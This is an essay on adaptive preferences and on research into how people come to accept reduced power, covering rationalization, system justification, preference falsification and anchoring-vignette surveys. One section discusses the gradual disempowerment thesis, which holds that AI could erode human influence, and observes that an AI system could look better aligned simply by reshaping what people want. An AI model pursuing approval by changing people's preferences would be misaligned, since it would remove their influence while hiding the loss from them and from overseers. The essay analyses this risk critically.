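# Adaptive preferences: when contentment hides a loss of power

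## What are adaptive preferences, and what could they hide?

An adaptive preference is a preference a person has because other options were closed to her, or seemed to be. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, gave the idea its usual name and took his example from the fable of the fox and the grapes. In La Fontaine's telling, a nearly starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis and wants to eat them. When he can't reach them, he says they are too green and fit only for louts. The grapes have not changed, and he has learned nothing new about them except that he can't have them.

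Elster calls the process adaptive preference formation. The philosopher Richard Holton points out in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book that the fable is a slightly imperfect illustration, because the fox also wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. An adaptive preference doesn't require such a mistake, since the fox could have stopped wanting the grapes without misjudging their taste. So correcting a person's false beliefs will not always bring back the old desire.

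Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately reshapes her desires to fit her circumstances, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. The planner knows what she is doing and has a reason for it, while the fox's desires change without his noticing. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) doubts that awareness alone is enough to distinguish the two, since hunger and most other ordinary desires also arise without anyone deciding on them.

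Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, here the view that a policy is good to the extent that it gives people what they want. He first set out the problem in a 1982 essay, also called *Sour grapes*, for a volume edited by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams. Suppose a utilitarian has to decide who gets the grapes. If she consults the fox's preferences, she will see no loss in excluding him, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so because he was sure he would be excluded, so it is hard to see how his preference could justify excluding him.

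A second fox who never cared for grapes would give the same answer, and in his case it would be a good reason to let somebody else have them. Anyone who looks only at what the two foxes want today will treat them alike.

Holton also points out that if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them completely, so the aim of satisfying wants would give no reason to choose one policy over another. Even partial adaptation biases the result towards whatever arrangement is already in place.

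### Why Sen and Nussbaum took up the idea

The fox misses one meal, but Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were concerned with people who are deprived for most of their lives. Some of these people say they are satisfied, so a government that bases its policies on reported satisfaction has no reason to change anything for them.

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, asks what it means to live well or badly and considers economists' answers, starting with pleasure. He describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure has made him content. Sen does not accept that this man is doing well just because he is happy. He grants that happiness is part of a good life, but objects to treating it as the only part.

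Sen thinks that counting desires instead of pleasures doesn't solve the problem, because it takes some confidence to desire things. People whom society has worn down may not desire what is beyond their means, because they lack hope and fear disappointment, though they might value those things on what he calls "serious and fearless reflection". An official who handed out help according to the strength of people's desires would therefore give the least to those who had learned to want the least. Sen accepts that different people's desires can be compared, but he thinks the comparisons mislead about who is better off. He proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be something of value.

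Nussbaum's most useful example, in *Women and Human Development*, is a group of severely malnourished women she talked with in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about their situation, and they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they were protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

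She writes that their discontent had "gone way up". Judged by satisfaction, the programme might well have counted as a failure, and the easiest way to keep satisfaction high would have been not to run it. Nussbaum uses the case to argue against what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally and policy should add them up. Before the programme, a subjective welfarist would have had to conclude that the women did not need clean water, since they were not asking for it.

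Nussbaum's evidence is limited because she met these women after the programme. Her account of their earlier state of mind is a reconstruction, as she acknowledges with the word "apparently". She could see for herself that they were now happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back, and she treats that as relevant too. She rejects the opposite extreme, the view that people's actual wishes have no bearing on what is good for them.

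Elster, Sen and Nussbaum use the term somewhat differently. As the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's concept describes a psychological process, whether or not the person is badly off. A millionaire who stops wanting yachts after losing one to a rival bidder would qualify. Sen and Nussbaum have deprived people in mind, and Nussbaum also judges preferences against a list of central human capabilities. Much of the later disagreement about adaptive preferences starts from this difference.

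### Four things that look alike from outside

Suppose a woman in lasting poverty says she is satisfied with her life. Her answer could have at least four different explanations, and only one is that, like the fox who couldn't reach the grapes, she has come to think less of what she can't have.

She may have had a change of desire. She once wanted schooling, or land in her own name, and now she does not.

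Or she may still want the land but have lowered the standard by which she judges how well she is doing, which psychologists and economists call her aspiration level. She would then no longer count the lack of land against her life. Sen sees nothing puzzling in a person who still values a thing and has learned to be happy without it. In another passage, which Robeyns quotes, he describes people in bad conditions who have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies".

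Ignorance of alternatives is different again. Unlike the fox, who knew what grapes were, a person who is unaware of the alternatives may never have wanted them. The women outside Mahabubnagar seem to be an example, since Nussbaum writes that they "knew no other way".

Finally, she may have a grievance that she keeps to herself. Vasanti, another of the Indian women in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse painful and bad, but to have put up with it as part of a woman's lot. She did not yet think of it as a violation of her rights. An outsider who saw only her conduct might have concluded that she accepted it. Nussbaum hesitates over whether "preference" is the right word for what kept Vasanti there. Her hesitation seems justified, because Vasanti was enduring the marriage and there is little sign that she had come to want it.

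Real people do not always fit a single category. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, never protested when the kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Nussbaum reports that she had no sense of being wronged, which sounds like ignorance of an idea rather than of a fact. Nussbaum also reports that Jayamma knew how things were and saw no point in getting upset over what would not change, which sounds more like a lowered standard, so her acceptance probably came from both.

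One way to tell the four apart is to ask what the woman would do if the missing option became available. If she is hiding a grievance, she would take it as soon as doing so was safe. If she has lowered her standards, she would take it too, and might be surprised by how much she minds having gone without it. If she didn't know about it, she would first have to learn what it is. If her desires have changed, she may turn it down even knowing all the facts. This is the hardest case, because her refusal looks just like that of someone who considered the matter freely and decided against it.

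### How power can fall while contentment holds steady

Disempowerment means losing the ability, alone or with others, to influence the outcomes that affect one's life. It concerns what a person could bring about, including things she doesn't currently want. Contentment means feeling or reporting satisfaction with one's situation, whatever the cause.

A person can stay satisfied while losing options. For example, a tenant can choose among three flats, A, B and C. She ranks them in that order and takes A. Then the landlord withdraws A and B. If she then comes to rank C first, she again has her first choice, and a questionnaire would record full satisfaction both times. But her option set, which is everything she could choose whether or not she wants it, has shrunk from three flats to one. If her old preferences returned, she could not act on them.

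Contentment can also survive a loss of power without any adaptation. If the landlord starts assigning flats himself and happens to give her A, she still gets the flat she likes best, and her tastes haven't changed, but she now has it only because he chose it for her. Her satisfaction is therefore very little evidence of how much she still decides. This doesn't prove that she is worse off overall, since people gladly, and often wisely, hand decisions to doctors and accountants.

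The same gap could in principle open for whole societies. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, replacing people with AI step by step could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that these systems have served people tolerably well largely because they could not run without them. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice also gave people some deliberate control. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both sources of influence weaken, and losses in one system spread to the others because economic power can be used to gain political and cultural influence. The paper's end point is a humanity unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently. Culture is especially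 important to the argument because it shapes what people want. Until now, ideas that badly damaged the communities that held them tended to disappear along with those communities. That check weakens once AI systems can produce, select and spread cultural material themselves, and the material that wins out may be whatever holds people's attention best. Kulveit and colleagues add that the early stages could look like prosperity, with wealth growing and human culture livelier than ever while people's share in the decisions shrinks.

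Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, which raises Elster's problem. If culture shapes human wants, and AI comes to shape culture, then a system could become better aligned in this sense simply by changing what people want. The fox is likewise satisfied once he stops wanting the grapes. The paper's definition of disempowerment is safer because it refers to influence, and changing what a person wants doesn't restore influence she has lost. Whether anything like this will happen is a separate question. The paper's thesis is a forecast based on argument, and the early stages it describes would be easy to mistake for good times.

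An invented case shows what the gap might look like in one person's work. A town councillor used to fight over the budget every year. Then she began using an AI assistant to draft proposals, which she rewrote. Later it ranked them as well, and she argued mostly about the ones near the top. By the end of the third year the assistant was in effect choosing, because she put forward whatever it ranked first. She no longer wants to do the choosing herself, and when a colleague asks, she rates the arrangement highly.

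She has lost no formal right and can still throw the list out, write her own proposal and vote as she likes. Her contentment could have any of the four explanations. Perhaps she has lost interest in budget fights because she no longer has a real part in them. Perhaps she used to judge a budget by what it won for her part of town and now judges it by whether it passes on time. She may not know which proposals the assistant ranked too low for her to notice. She may even resent the arrangement and suspect that complaining would make her look out of date. A fifth possibility is that nothing has gone wrong, and she tried the assistant, found its budgets at least as good as hers, and now spends the time with residents.

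Her high rating is consistent with all five. It also leaves out the residents, who influenced the budget partly through her willingness to fight about it. A better test would be to switch the assistant off for one budget round and see whether she could still put together her own proposal, and whether she wanted to.

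## Why do people come to accept having less power?

The fox and the town councillor are invented, so they can't show how often real people stop wanting what they have lost. Psychologists have studied this by telling people they are about to lose a freedom and then asking how they feel about it.

### Restrictions that look certain

Two theories make opposite predictions about how people respond to losing a freedom. According to reactance theory, they want it more. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm and colleagues had people rate records, and those who learned that they couldn't choose a particular record as a gift found it much more desirable than before. Research on rationalization predicts that people will play down what they have lost and find good points in the restriction.

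Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the two theories are right about different cases. People rationalize a restriction if it is certain and permanent, and resist it if there is any chance of escape. Brehm's participants, for example, could still have bought the record in a shop.

To test this, the researchers had 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that the law would come into effect only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much such limits would annoy them. Students told that the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably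 than the control group did. Those told that it was only probable viewed them less favourably, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects appeared only among frequent drivers, since students who seldom drove had little to lose.

Laurin and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the students had simply taken the lack of opposition as a sign that the law was a good one. They had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, planned by India in half of the texts and by the United States in the other half. A law without opponents should look equally sensible in either country, but the text about India had no clear effect on how much people valued using their phones. Among those who read about the United States, people who were told the ban was certain considered phone use less important than the control group did. People who were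 told that officials might still reject the ban considered it more important, whether the text called the chance of rejection quite small or reasonable.

The second experiment comes close to the fable, because the participants changed how much they valued the forbidden thing itself. But nobody had lost anything, since they had only read a short text online. There were also only about thirty people in each group, and the researchers measured their attitudes once. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that certainty is always enough to make people rationalize a restriction. If the American government announced that it would arrange all marriages, they think people might be too appalled to rationalize it.

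Whether people believe they can escape a restriction may matter more than whether they actually can, so a person could stop wanting something she could still have.

People may also accept a restriction because they don't notice it. In later experiments, reported in *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people responded positively to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. They also responded positively when something drew their attention to it but they had little mental capacity to spare for thinking about it.

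Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of attitudes just before and just after a real change took effect. In one, San Francisco residents surveyed after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more favourable to it than those surveyed before. But according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin had only 29 responses from the day before the ban and 50 from the following week. The two groups were also made up of different people, so the study is suggestive at best.

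Her study of a smoking ban in Ontario was better designed. She asked 248 smokers to estimate how much of their smoking they did in the parks and on the restaurant patios where the law would forbid it. About half answered again two days before the law took effect, and their estimates did not change. The others answered again two days after it took effect, and they remembered smoking less in those places than they had first reported. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* suggests that this second group adjusted their answers to minimize how much the law seemed to affect them. They may have made the loss look smaller while still wanting to smoke on patios as much as ever.

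The largest study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration. They gave their views in early December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after he took office. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The shift also appeared among those who had preferred another candidate, those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration and those who said they had learned nothing new about him, so it is unlikely that they had just found him better than they feared. Laurin had registered her design and analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

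Still, every participant lived through the inauguration, so there was no comparison group, and three days is too short to show lasting acceptance. The change among people who viewed his presidency negatively may have been slight. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, Laurin notes that people often intensely dislike the status quo. According to the same article, support for abortion rights rose in the year after the US Supreme Court ruled in Roe v. Wade, while the Court's decision to legalize same-sex marriage changed opinion less.

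Another reason for caution is that rationalization research draws partly on cognitive dissonance theory, and the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat one of that theory's classic experiments failed, as Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss in *When replication fails*. The theory holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. In the original experiment, people who freely agreed to argue against their own view tended to move towards the view they argued for. Laurin used different methods, so the failure doesn't refute her findings, but it makes independent repetitions of her studies more important.

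### Comparing oneself with people in the same position

People can remember what life was like before a new law took effect. But someone paid less than a colleague may have been paid less from the start, and she will notice only if she compares their pay.

For *Relative Deprivation and Working Women* (1982), the psychologist Faye Crosby had interviewers visit 405 adults aged 25 to 40 in Newton, a suburb of Boston. The sample included men and women in jobs of high and low prestige, and housewives. The employed women earned less than men in comparable jobs but were about as satisfied. They were aware of discrimination and objected that women in general were underpaid, but on the whole they did not feel underpaid themselves. Crosby called this the paradox of the contented female worker.

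One explanation, which the psychologist Brenda Major developed, is that people judge their pay by comparing it with what others like them earn. If the men in an office earn 100 and the women earn 80 for the same work, a woman who compares her pay with that of the women around her will find it normal. She may come to think that she deserves 80 and be satisfied with it. Her aspiration level is low, although she may want money as much as any man does.

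Women tend to be at least as satisfied with their jobs as men, even though their jobs are worse on average. This pattern seems solid. Mueller and Kim (2008), in *The contented female worker*, found it in survey data from 30 countries and call it essentially universal, but it has been harder to explain. Their data did not support the idea that women feel entitled to less. They thought the most promising explanations were based on fairness, including the idea that women compare themselves with other women.

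A survey of 170 full-time lawyers in Texas suggests that the comparison theory is too simple. The women earned 64 per cent of what the men earned, or 78 per cent after allowing for age and experience, yet they were no less satisfied with their pay. But when asked to choose a colleague whose pay they would compare with their own, only 36 per cent of the women chose another woman. The colleagues the women chose earned less than those the men chose, apparently because both sexes picked people close to them in rank and experience. So a woman's standards may stay low because she compares herself with her equals at work, whatever their sex. If women hold most of the junior posts, she will not learn this from such comparisons. Only about one in eight of the lawyers sent the questionnaire returned it, so the percentages are rough.

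Equal satisfaction is also weak evidence that anyone has adapted, because people want more from a job than money. A woman who accepts lower pay in exchange for shorter hours may have got the job she wanted.

Comparison with others would matter most if everyone lost power together. If every councillor in the country let an assistant choose the budget, none of them could compare themselves with a colleague who still had more say.

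### Is there a motive to defend the system?

In 1994, the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people are also motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair, even when those arrangements treat them badly. They called this system justification. As Jost explains in ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, psychologists had already studied how people defend themselves and their groups, but neither tendency readily explains why some disadvantaged people accept unflattering stereotypes of their own group. In *A quarter century of system justification theory*, Jost (2019) describes how the theory later grew to cover judgments about fairness, legitimacy and what people deserve.

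Believing that things are fair is comforting. Jost writes in his 2020 book, quoted in the blog post *Jost introduces system justification theory* (2023), that people who rationalize the system feel better and are more satisfied with the status quo. He says they are also less willing to protest on behalf of the disadvantaged, even if they are disadvantaged themselves. If he is right, believing the system is fair makes people with little power feel better about their position and less likely to try to change it.

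For *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people of neither party before the 2000 US presidential election, and varied how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore each seemed to win. In this survey and a second study, people found an outcome more desirable the more likely it seemed, but only if they felt involved in it. The result fits the fable of the fox and the grapes. It is weaker evidence for a separate motive to defend the system, because people could have been sparing themselves disappointment, and because losing an election is much milder than lifelong disadvantage.

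Critics object that disadvantaged people often don't think the system is fair. In the studies reported in *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013), low-status people were more likely than high-status people to see a gap between the goals of the American system and its results. They were more dissatisfied with the system and more in favour of policies to reduce its inequalities. People of every status endorsed the system's ideals more to promote a better system than to defend the existing one. For example, a cleaner who agrees that hard work should be rewarded may be complaining that hers isn't. Researchers who treat her agreement as support for the system would wrongly conclude that she is content with it.

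Other psychologists accept that some disadvantaged people defend the system, but think loyalty to a group and hope for its future could explain this without a special motive. A poor citizen may be proud of her country because it is hers, or she may expect people like her to do better in the long run under the present rules.

Jost replies that the motive to justify the system competes with people's wish to think well of themselves and their own group. So the theory doesn't predict that disadvantaged people will always support the system, or that they will support it more than those at the top. This answers the objection but makes the theory hard to test. If support for the system is evidence of the motive, and opposition only means that other motives were stronger, almost any result will fit. Researchers could test the theory better by specifying in advance when each motive will be stronger.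 Laurin's 2012 experiments did something like this by testing the prediction that people rationalize a restriction that is certain to take effect and resist one that might not.

### Poverty, and whether people get used to anything

If people adapted to every lasting condition, those who became poor should grow more satisfied again over the years. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) tested this in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, using a German survey that questions the same people every year. Between 1985 and 2012, almost 54,000 people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. A person counted as poor if her household's income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median.

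The researchers compared each person with herself at other times, so differences in cheerfulness between people didn't affect the results. Someone just below the poverty line rated her life 0.14 points lower than when she wasn't poor. At half the poverty line the gap was 0.35 points, about as large as the drop when a couple separates.

They then compared people's satisfaction before they became poor with their satisfaction in each year of poverty, using 8,115 cases in which someone became poor for the first time since joining the survey. Satisfaction was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in the first year, and it generally stayed about that much lower for as long as the poverty lasted.

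Women who had been poor for five years or more were a partial exception. Their satisfaction rose somewhat, but the rise came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor, and it may have had more to do with widowhood. Fewer than 300 of the women's roughly 4,600 spells of poverty lasted that long.

Clark and colleagues also considered whether people might be adapting to poverty while getting poorer, so that the two effects cancelled out. Their result stayed the same when they accounted for how poor people were. People who had become poor through losing a job recovered more than others, but probably because some of them found work again while remaining poor.

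So people don't get used to everything, at least if getting used to something means becoming as satisfied as before. Earlier work with the same German survey found that satisfaction tends to recover after widowhood or divorce, but hardly at all during unemployment. Anyone who attributes a person's contentment after a loss to adaptation therefore needs evidence that people adapt to that particular loss.

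The study provides less evidence about the people who worried Sen and Nussbaum. The researchers tested for adaptation by comparing people's satisfaction before and after they became poor, so the test leaves out anyone who was already poor when they joined the survey, including those who had never known anything else. A woman who grew up without clean water has no earlier level of satisfaction to return to, and her standards may have been low from the start.

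Having reason to hope may also explain why the Germans in the study did not adapt. Most of their spells of poverty were fairly short, and Laurin's experiments suggest that people keep valuing what they might still get back. This is speculation, because the analysis did not include how permanent people thought their poverty was.

People may also get used to losing power more easily than to losing money. Every bill reminds a poor household of its poverty, but a resident who has lost her influence over the council's budget may not miss it until she wants something changed, which could be years later.

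### When people only pretend to be content

Complaining to an employer, a landlord or the secret police can be dangerous, so some apparent acceptance is likely to be pretence. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, or misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He wanted to explain, among other things, why the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which had seemed secure for decades, collapsed within months in 1989.

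Kuran's explanation depends on each person's threshold, which is the share of the population she needs to see protesting before she will join. In his example, ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. That is only 10 per cent of the population, and everyone else's threshold is at least 20 per cent, so nobody joins her. To a visitor, the other nine would appear content.

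Suppose that one of the two people at 20 becomes a little braver, so that her threshold drops to 10. She joins, which brings the turnout to 20 per cent. That is enough for the other person at 20 to join, which brings it to 30, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street. Only one person's threshold has changed, and only slightly. The citizens could be as surprised as the visitor, because each of them had seen only how the others behaved in public. Kuran reports that in a poll of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, about three quarters said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

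The political scientist James C. Scott tried to hear what people said in private when he lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia in the late 1970s. Combine harvesters had taken away much of the poorer villagers' paid work. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he describes how these villagers were usually polite to the richer farmers but complained about them among themselves. They also worked slowly and stole rice, and groups of women quietly tried to boycott farmers who had hired the machines. Anyone who saw them only with the farmers would have thought they accepted their position.

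In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott calls the talk that subordinates keep from the powerful a hidden transcript. He thinks observers who hear only what subordinates say in public greatly overestimate how many of them believe their position is just. He also doubts the milder view that they can't imagine anything else. But he allows that people may accept a low position if they expect to hold the higher one some day, or if their rulers watch and isolate them so thoroughly that they can't talk to each other.

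People are not always sincere in private either. A servant who likes her employer may hide it from the other servants, for much the same reason that they hide their dislike from him. Kuran's argument applies to any group that can punish a person for disagreeing.

Even so, feigned contentment should look different from real contentment. People who are pretending will change their answers depending on who is listening, and they will quietly take a forbidden option when they think it is safe. Their rulers will probably keep paying for informers, which would make little sense if everyone were satisfied. When the danger passes, people who were pretending should have detailed complaints ready about things that happened years ago. Someone who was really content would need time to become dissatisfied, and perhaps new information, as the women near Mahabubnagar did.

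A sudden revolt can follow either sincere acceptance or pretence. Writing during the uprisings in the Middle East that began in late 2010, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons suggested that citizens may sincerely rationalize a regime while it seems permanent, then begin to resent it when they learn that similar regimes have fallen. Kuran would also expect a revolt, but by people who had resented the regime all along. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence from before the revolt, such as diaries or conversations like those Scott heard in the village. Later recollections are less reliable, because by then people have good reason to say that they were always against the regime.

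## Can satisfaction surveys show whether people have power?

Researchers seldom have diaries or overheard conversations, so they usually rely on surveys. To judge how far to trust the answers, they need other information about the same people. This is hard to get for power but easier for health, because doctors can examine people and governments count deaths.

### Healthier people who report more illness

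In *Health*, an editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, Sen (2002) compared two Indian states. People in Kerala could expect to live to about 74, and nearly all young people there could read. People in Bihar died earlier and had very poor schools and hospitals. Yet Kerala had the highest rate of self-reported illness in India, by a wide margin, and Bihar had one of the lowest. Americans reported more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease. Anyone who relied on these reports alone would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

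Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and access to doctors are better at recognizing illness. Someone who has never seen a condition treated may consider it a natural part of life. In earlier work he had used a 1944 survey, from the year after the Bengal famine, in which widowers complained about their health far more often than widows did, but he did not conclude that the widows were healthier.

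The comparison between the Indian states and the United States is rough because Sen's charts use Indian illness figures from the mid-1970s, American ones from the mid-1980s and life expectancies from the mid-1990s. But later surveys show the same pattern. People in Kerala reported 112 illnesses per 1,000 inhabitants in 1995 and 294 in 2018, compared with national figures of 56 and 79, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*. Bihar has stayed far below the national average, according to *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017).

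Part of the gap may be real, because people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases, which account for a growing share of the illness Indians report. But longer lives are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Sen's chart counted acute conditions, and he notes that Kerala's rate is also higher among people of the same age.

A better test is to compare what a person reports with what a medical examination finds. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) did this for high blood pressure and lung disease, and found that self-reports substantially understated both. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many people who had it may not have known, much as the women outside Mahabubnagar did not know they were malnourished. Onur and Velamuri also point out that people's ratings of their general health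 reliably predict mortality. Self-reports therefore do contain information, but they are most misleading in comparisons between groups with different education and medical care.

Questions about power have the same weakness. Whether a woman says she has "some say" in government depends on both how much say she has and how much she thinks counts as "some."

### How five invented people reversed a ranking

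In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The possible answers were no say at all, little say, some say, a lot of say and unlimited say.

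The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did. This was hard to believe, because Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers widely considered free and fair, and nothing like that had happened in China.

The researchers had also asked everyone to rate five invented people, described in short sketches known as anchoring vignettes, on the same scale. All five lack clean drinking water, but they differ in what they can do about it. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane could vote for an opposition party that has made the same promise, but the government is certain to win. In Toshiro's area, local leaders could act but have decided that industry comes first. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government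 cares and suffers in silence.

Moses has the same amount of say whoever is rating him. So if one respondent gives him "no say at all" and another gives him "some say", they must be using the words differently, and the researchers can correct for that. The table shows this correction for two imaginary respondents and three of the vignettes.

| Person rated | Ana's answer | Mei's answer |
|---|---|---|
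| Herself | Little say | Some say |
| Moses | No say at all | Some say |
| Jane | Some say | A lot of say |
| Alison | A lot of say | Unlimited say |

Mei appears to have more say than Ana if we look only at the first row. But Mei puts herself level with Moses, while Ana puts herself above Moses and below Jane. King and colleagues ignore the words and record only these positions. The scores run from 1 for a person who rates herself below Moses, to 2 for level with him, 3 for between him and Jane, and so on up to 7 for above Alison. Ana gets a 3 and Mei a 2, which reverses their order in the first row.

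In the real answers too, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese once the researchers placed people relative to the vignettes. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below Moses's.

A statistical version of the method that accounted for age, sex and education gave the same result. The Chinese respondents scored 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexican respondents in the raw answers, but 0.36 below them after correction. The Chinese respondents had less say, but their standards for what counted as having a say were even lower, so they reported having more.

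Fear of the authorities probably doesn't explain the reversal. If Chinese respondents had exaggerated their own say to be safe, while rating the invented people honestly, they would have placed themselves too high relative to Moses, and the true gap between the countries would be even larger than the corrected one.

The researchers had no independent measure of political influence, so they had to judge the corrected ranking by what they knew about the two countries. They therefore also tried the method on eyesight, which they could check. Surveys in China and Slovakia asked people how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across a road, and a random half of the respondents took an eye-chart test. The Chinese respondents had clearly worse vision on the chart test. The survey answers showed no significant difference between the countries, but after a correction with vignettes they also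 showed worse vision in China.

The study of political say covered only a few provinces in each country at one point in time, so it can't show that anyone's standards had fallen. It also measured what people mean by a phrase, which is not quite the same as what they are satisfied with. A woman might report having "some say" and be furious that she doesn't have more.

### The two assumptions behind the correction

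The method depends on two assumptions. The first, called response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the invented people. But King and colleagues point out that people who feel inferior to those in the vignettes might set a higher standard for rating themselves as having "a lot of say".

The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each description in the same way. This would fail if some respondents thought a vignette was about influence through elections and others thought it was about personal connections. When preparing questions about health, for example, the researchers had considered describing a very healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar, or even mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone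 who could run only five.

Later researchers tested both assumptions, mostly with questions about health, where they could compare people's answers with physical or mental tests. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, studied older people in England. To test vignette equivalence, they checked whether different groups saw the same difference between two vignettes. If educated people see two invented patients as very different and others see them as much alike, the two groups are not picturing the same patients. To test response consistency, they used objective measurements to work out what scale people applied to themselves, and compared it with the scale those people applied to the vignettes. Both assumptions failed for physical and mental functioning, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency.

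The method is most needed for comparing countries, but it may be least reliable there. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* reports a test of the method on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Neither assumption held between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in most of the African ones but failed in most of the Asian ones.

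Attempts to repair the method have had mixed results. King and colleagues recommended giving the invented people names that suit the respondent's sex and culture, so that she will judge them as she judges herself. But *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) reports that this matching sometimes seems to make no difference. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of the text with pictures, partly because the method's assumptions often fail.

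These failures make the size of any correction doubtful, but they are less of a threat to the finding that people in different places can mean different things by the same answer. The reversal between China and Mexico was large, and it fits what else is known about the two countries. A correction that moved two similar countries slightly apart would deserve much less trust.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) offers evidence that people use rating scales more uniformly than this might suggest. Most departures from an evenly spaced scale were small, and they had little to do with what kind of person was answering. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to average satisfaction scores. But two people can both space their answers evenly and still mean different things by the same score. One woman might need twice as much influence as another before she rates it 5 out of 10, and the spacing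 of their answers wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Where low standards come from

If authoritarian rule lowered people's standards for their government, that would look like adaptation to a lack of power. Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, tested this with vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. People in authoritarian countries tended to apply lower standards when rating their government's responsiveness and their trust in it. But these countries differ in many other ways, so Zhou ran a second survey in Beijing and Taipei, which share a language and much of their culture but have different political systems, and also looked at Taiwan's economic history. Zhou concluded that fast economic growth was more likely than authoritarian rule to have caused the low standards.

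This is a problem for anyone who cites satisfaction with an authoritarian government as proof of adaptation. But it may not reassure people who worry about hidden losses of power. If growth makes people easier to please, they could become more satisfied with their government without gaining any influence over it.

Low standards are only one reason people might rate a bad system highly. In *Nothing to see here, move along*, Hadarics (2025) used surveys from 31 European countries and found that people with authoritarian tendencies thought democracy was working better in countries where it was working worse. He attributes this to motivated misperception. Such people are mistaken about the facts, so correcting only for their standards would not be enough.

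Questions about trust are especially hard to interpret. People may exaggerate their trust in an authoritarian government out of fear, while people in democracies may understate theirs to avoid looking naive. *In Government We Trust* therefore tries to measure trust in China indirectly. Li (2025), in *Political Trust in China*, thinks that even a sincere answer means something different there. Chinese citizens can't withdraw their trust at an election, so in his view their trust is closer to a hope that the government will behave well than to an expectation they can enforce. If so, a high trust score may partly reflect a lack of power.

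### A simple model of slow and sudden loss

Researchers usually use vignettes to compare people at one moment. Someone who loses power gradually raises a different problem, because her standard may fall along with her power. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this could hide the loss.

Let p be the power a person has, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let a be her aspiration level on the same scale. How she feels about her power, g, is the difference between them:

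g = p − a

She starts with p and a both at 100, so g is 0 and she feels no loss. Each year her aspiration level moves towards her actual power by a share k of the gap.

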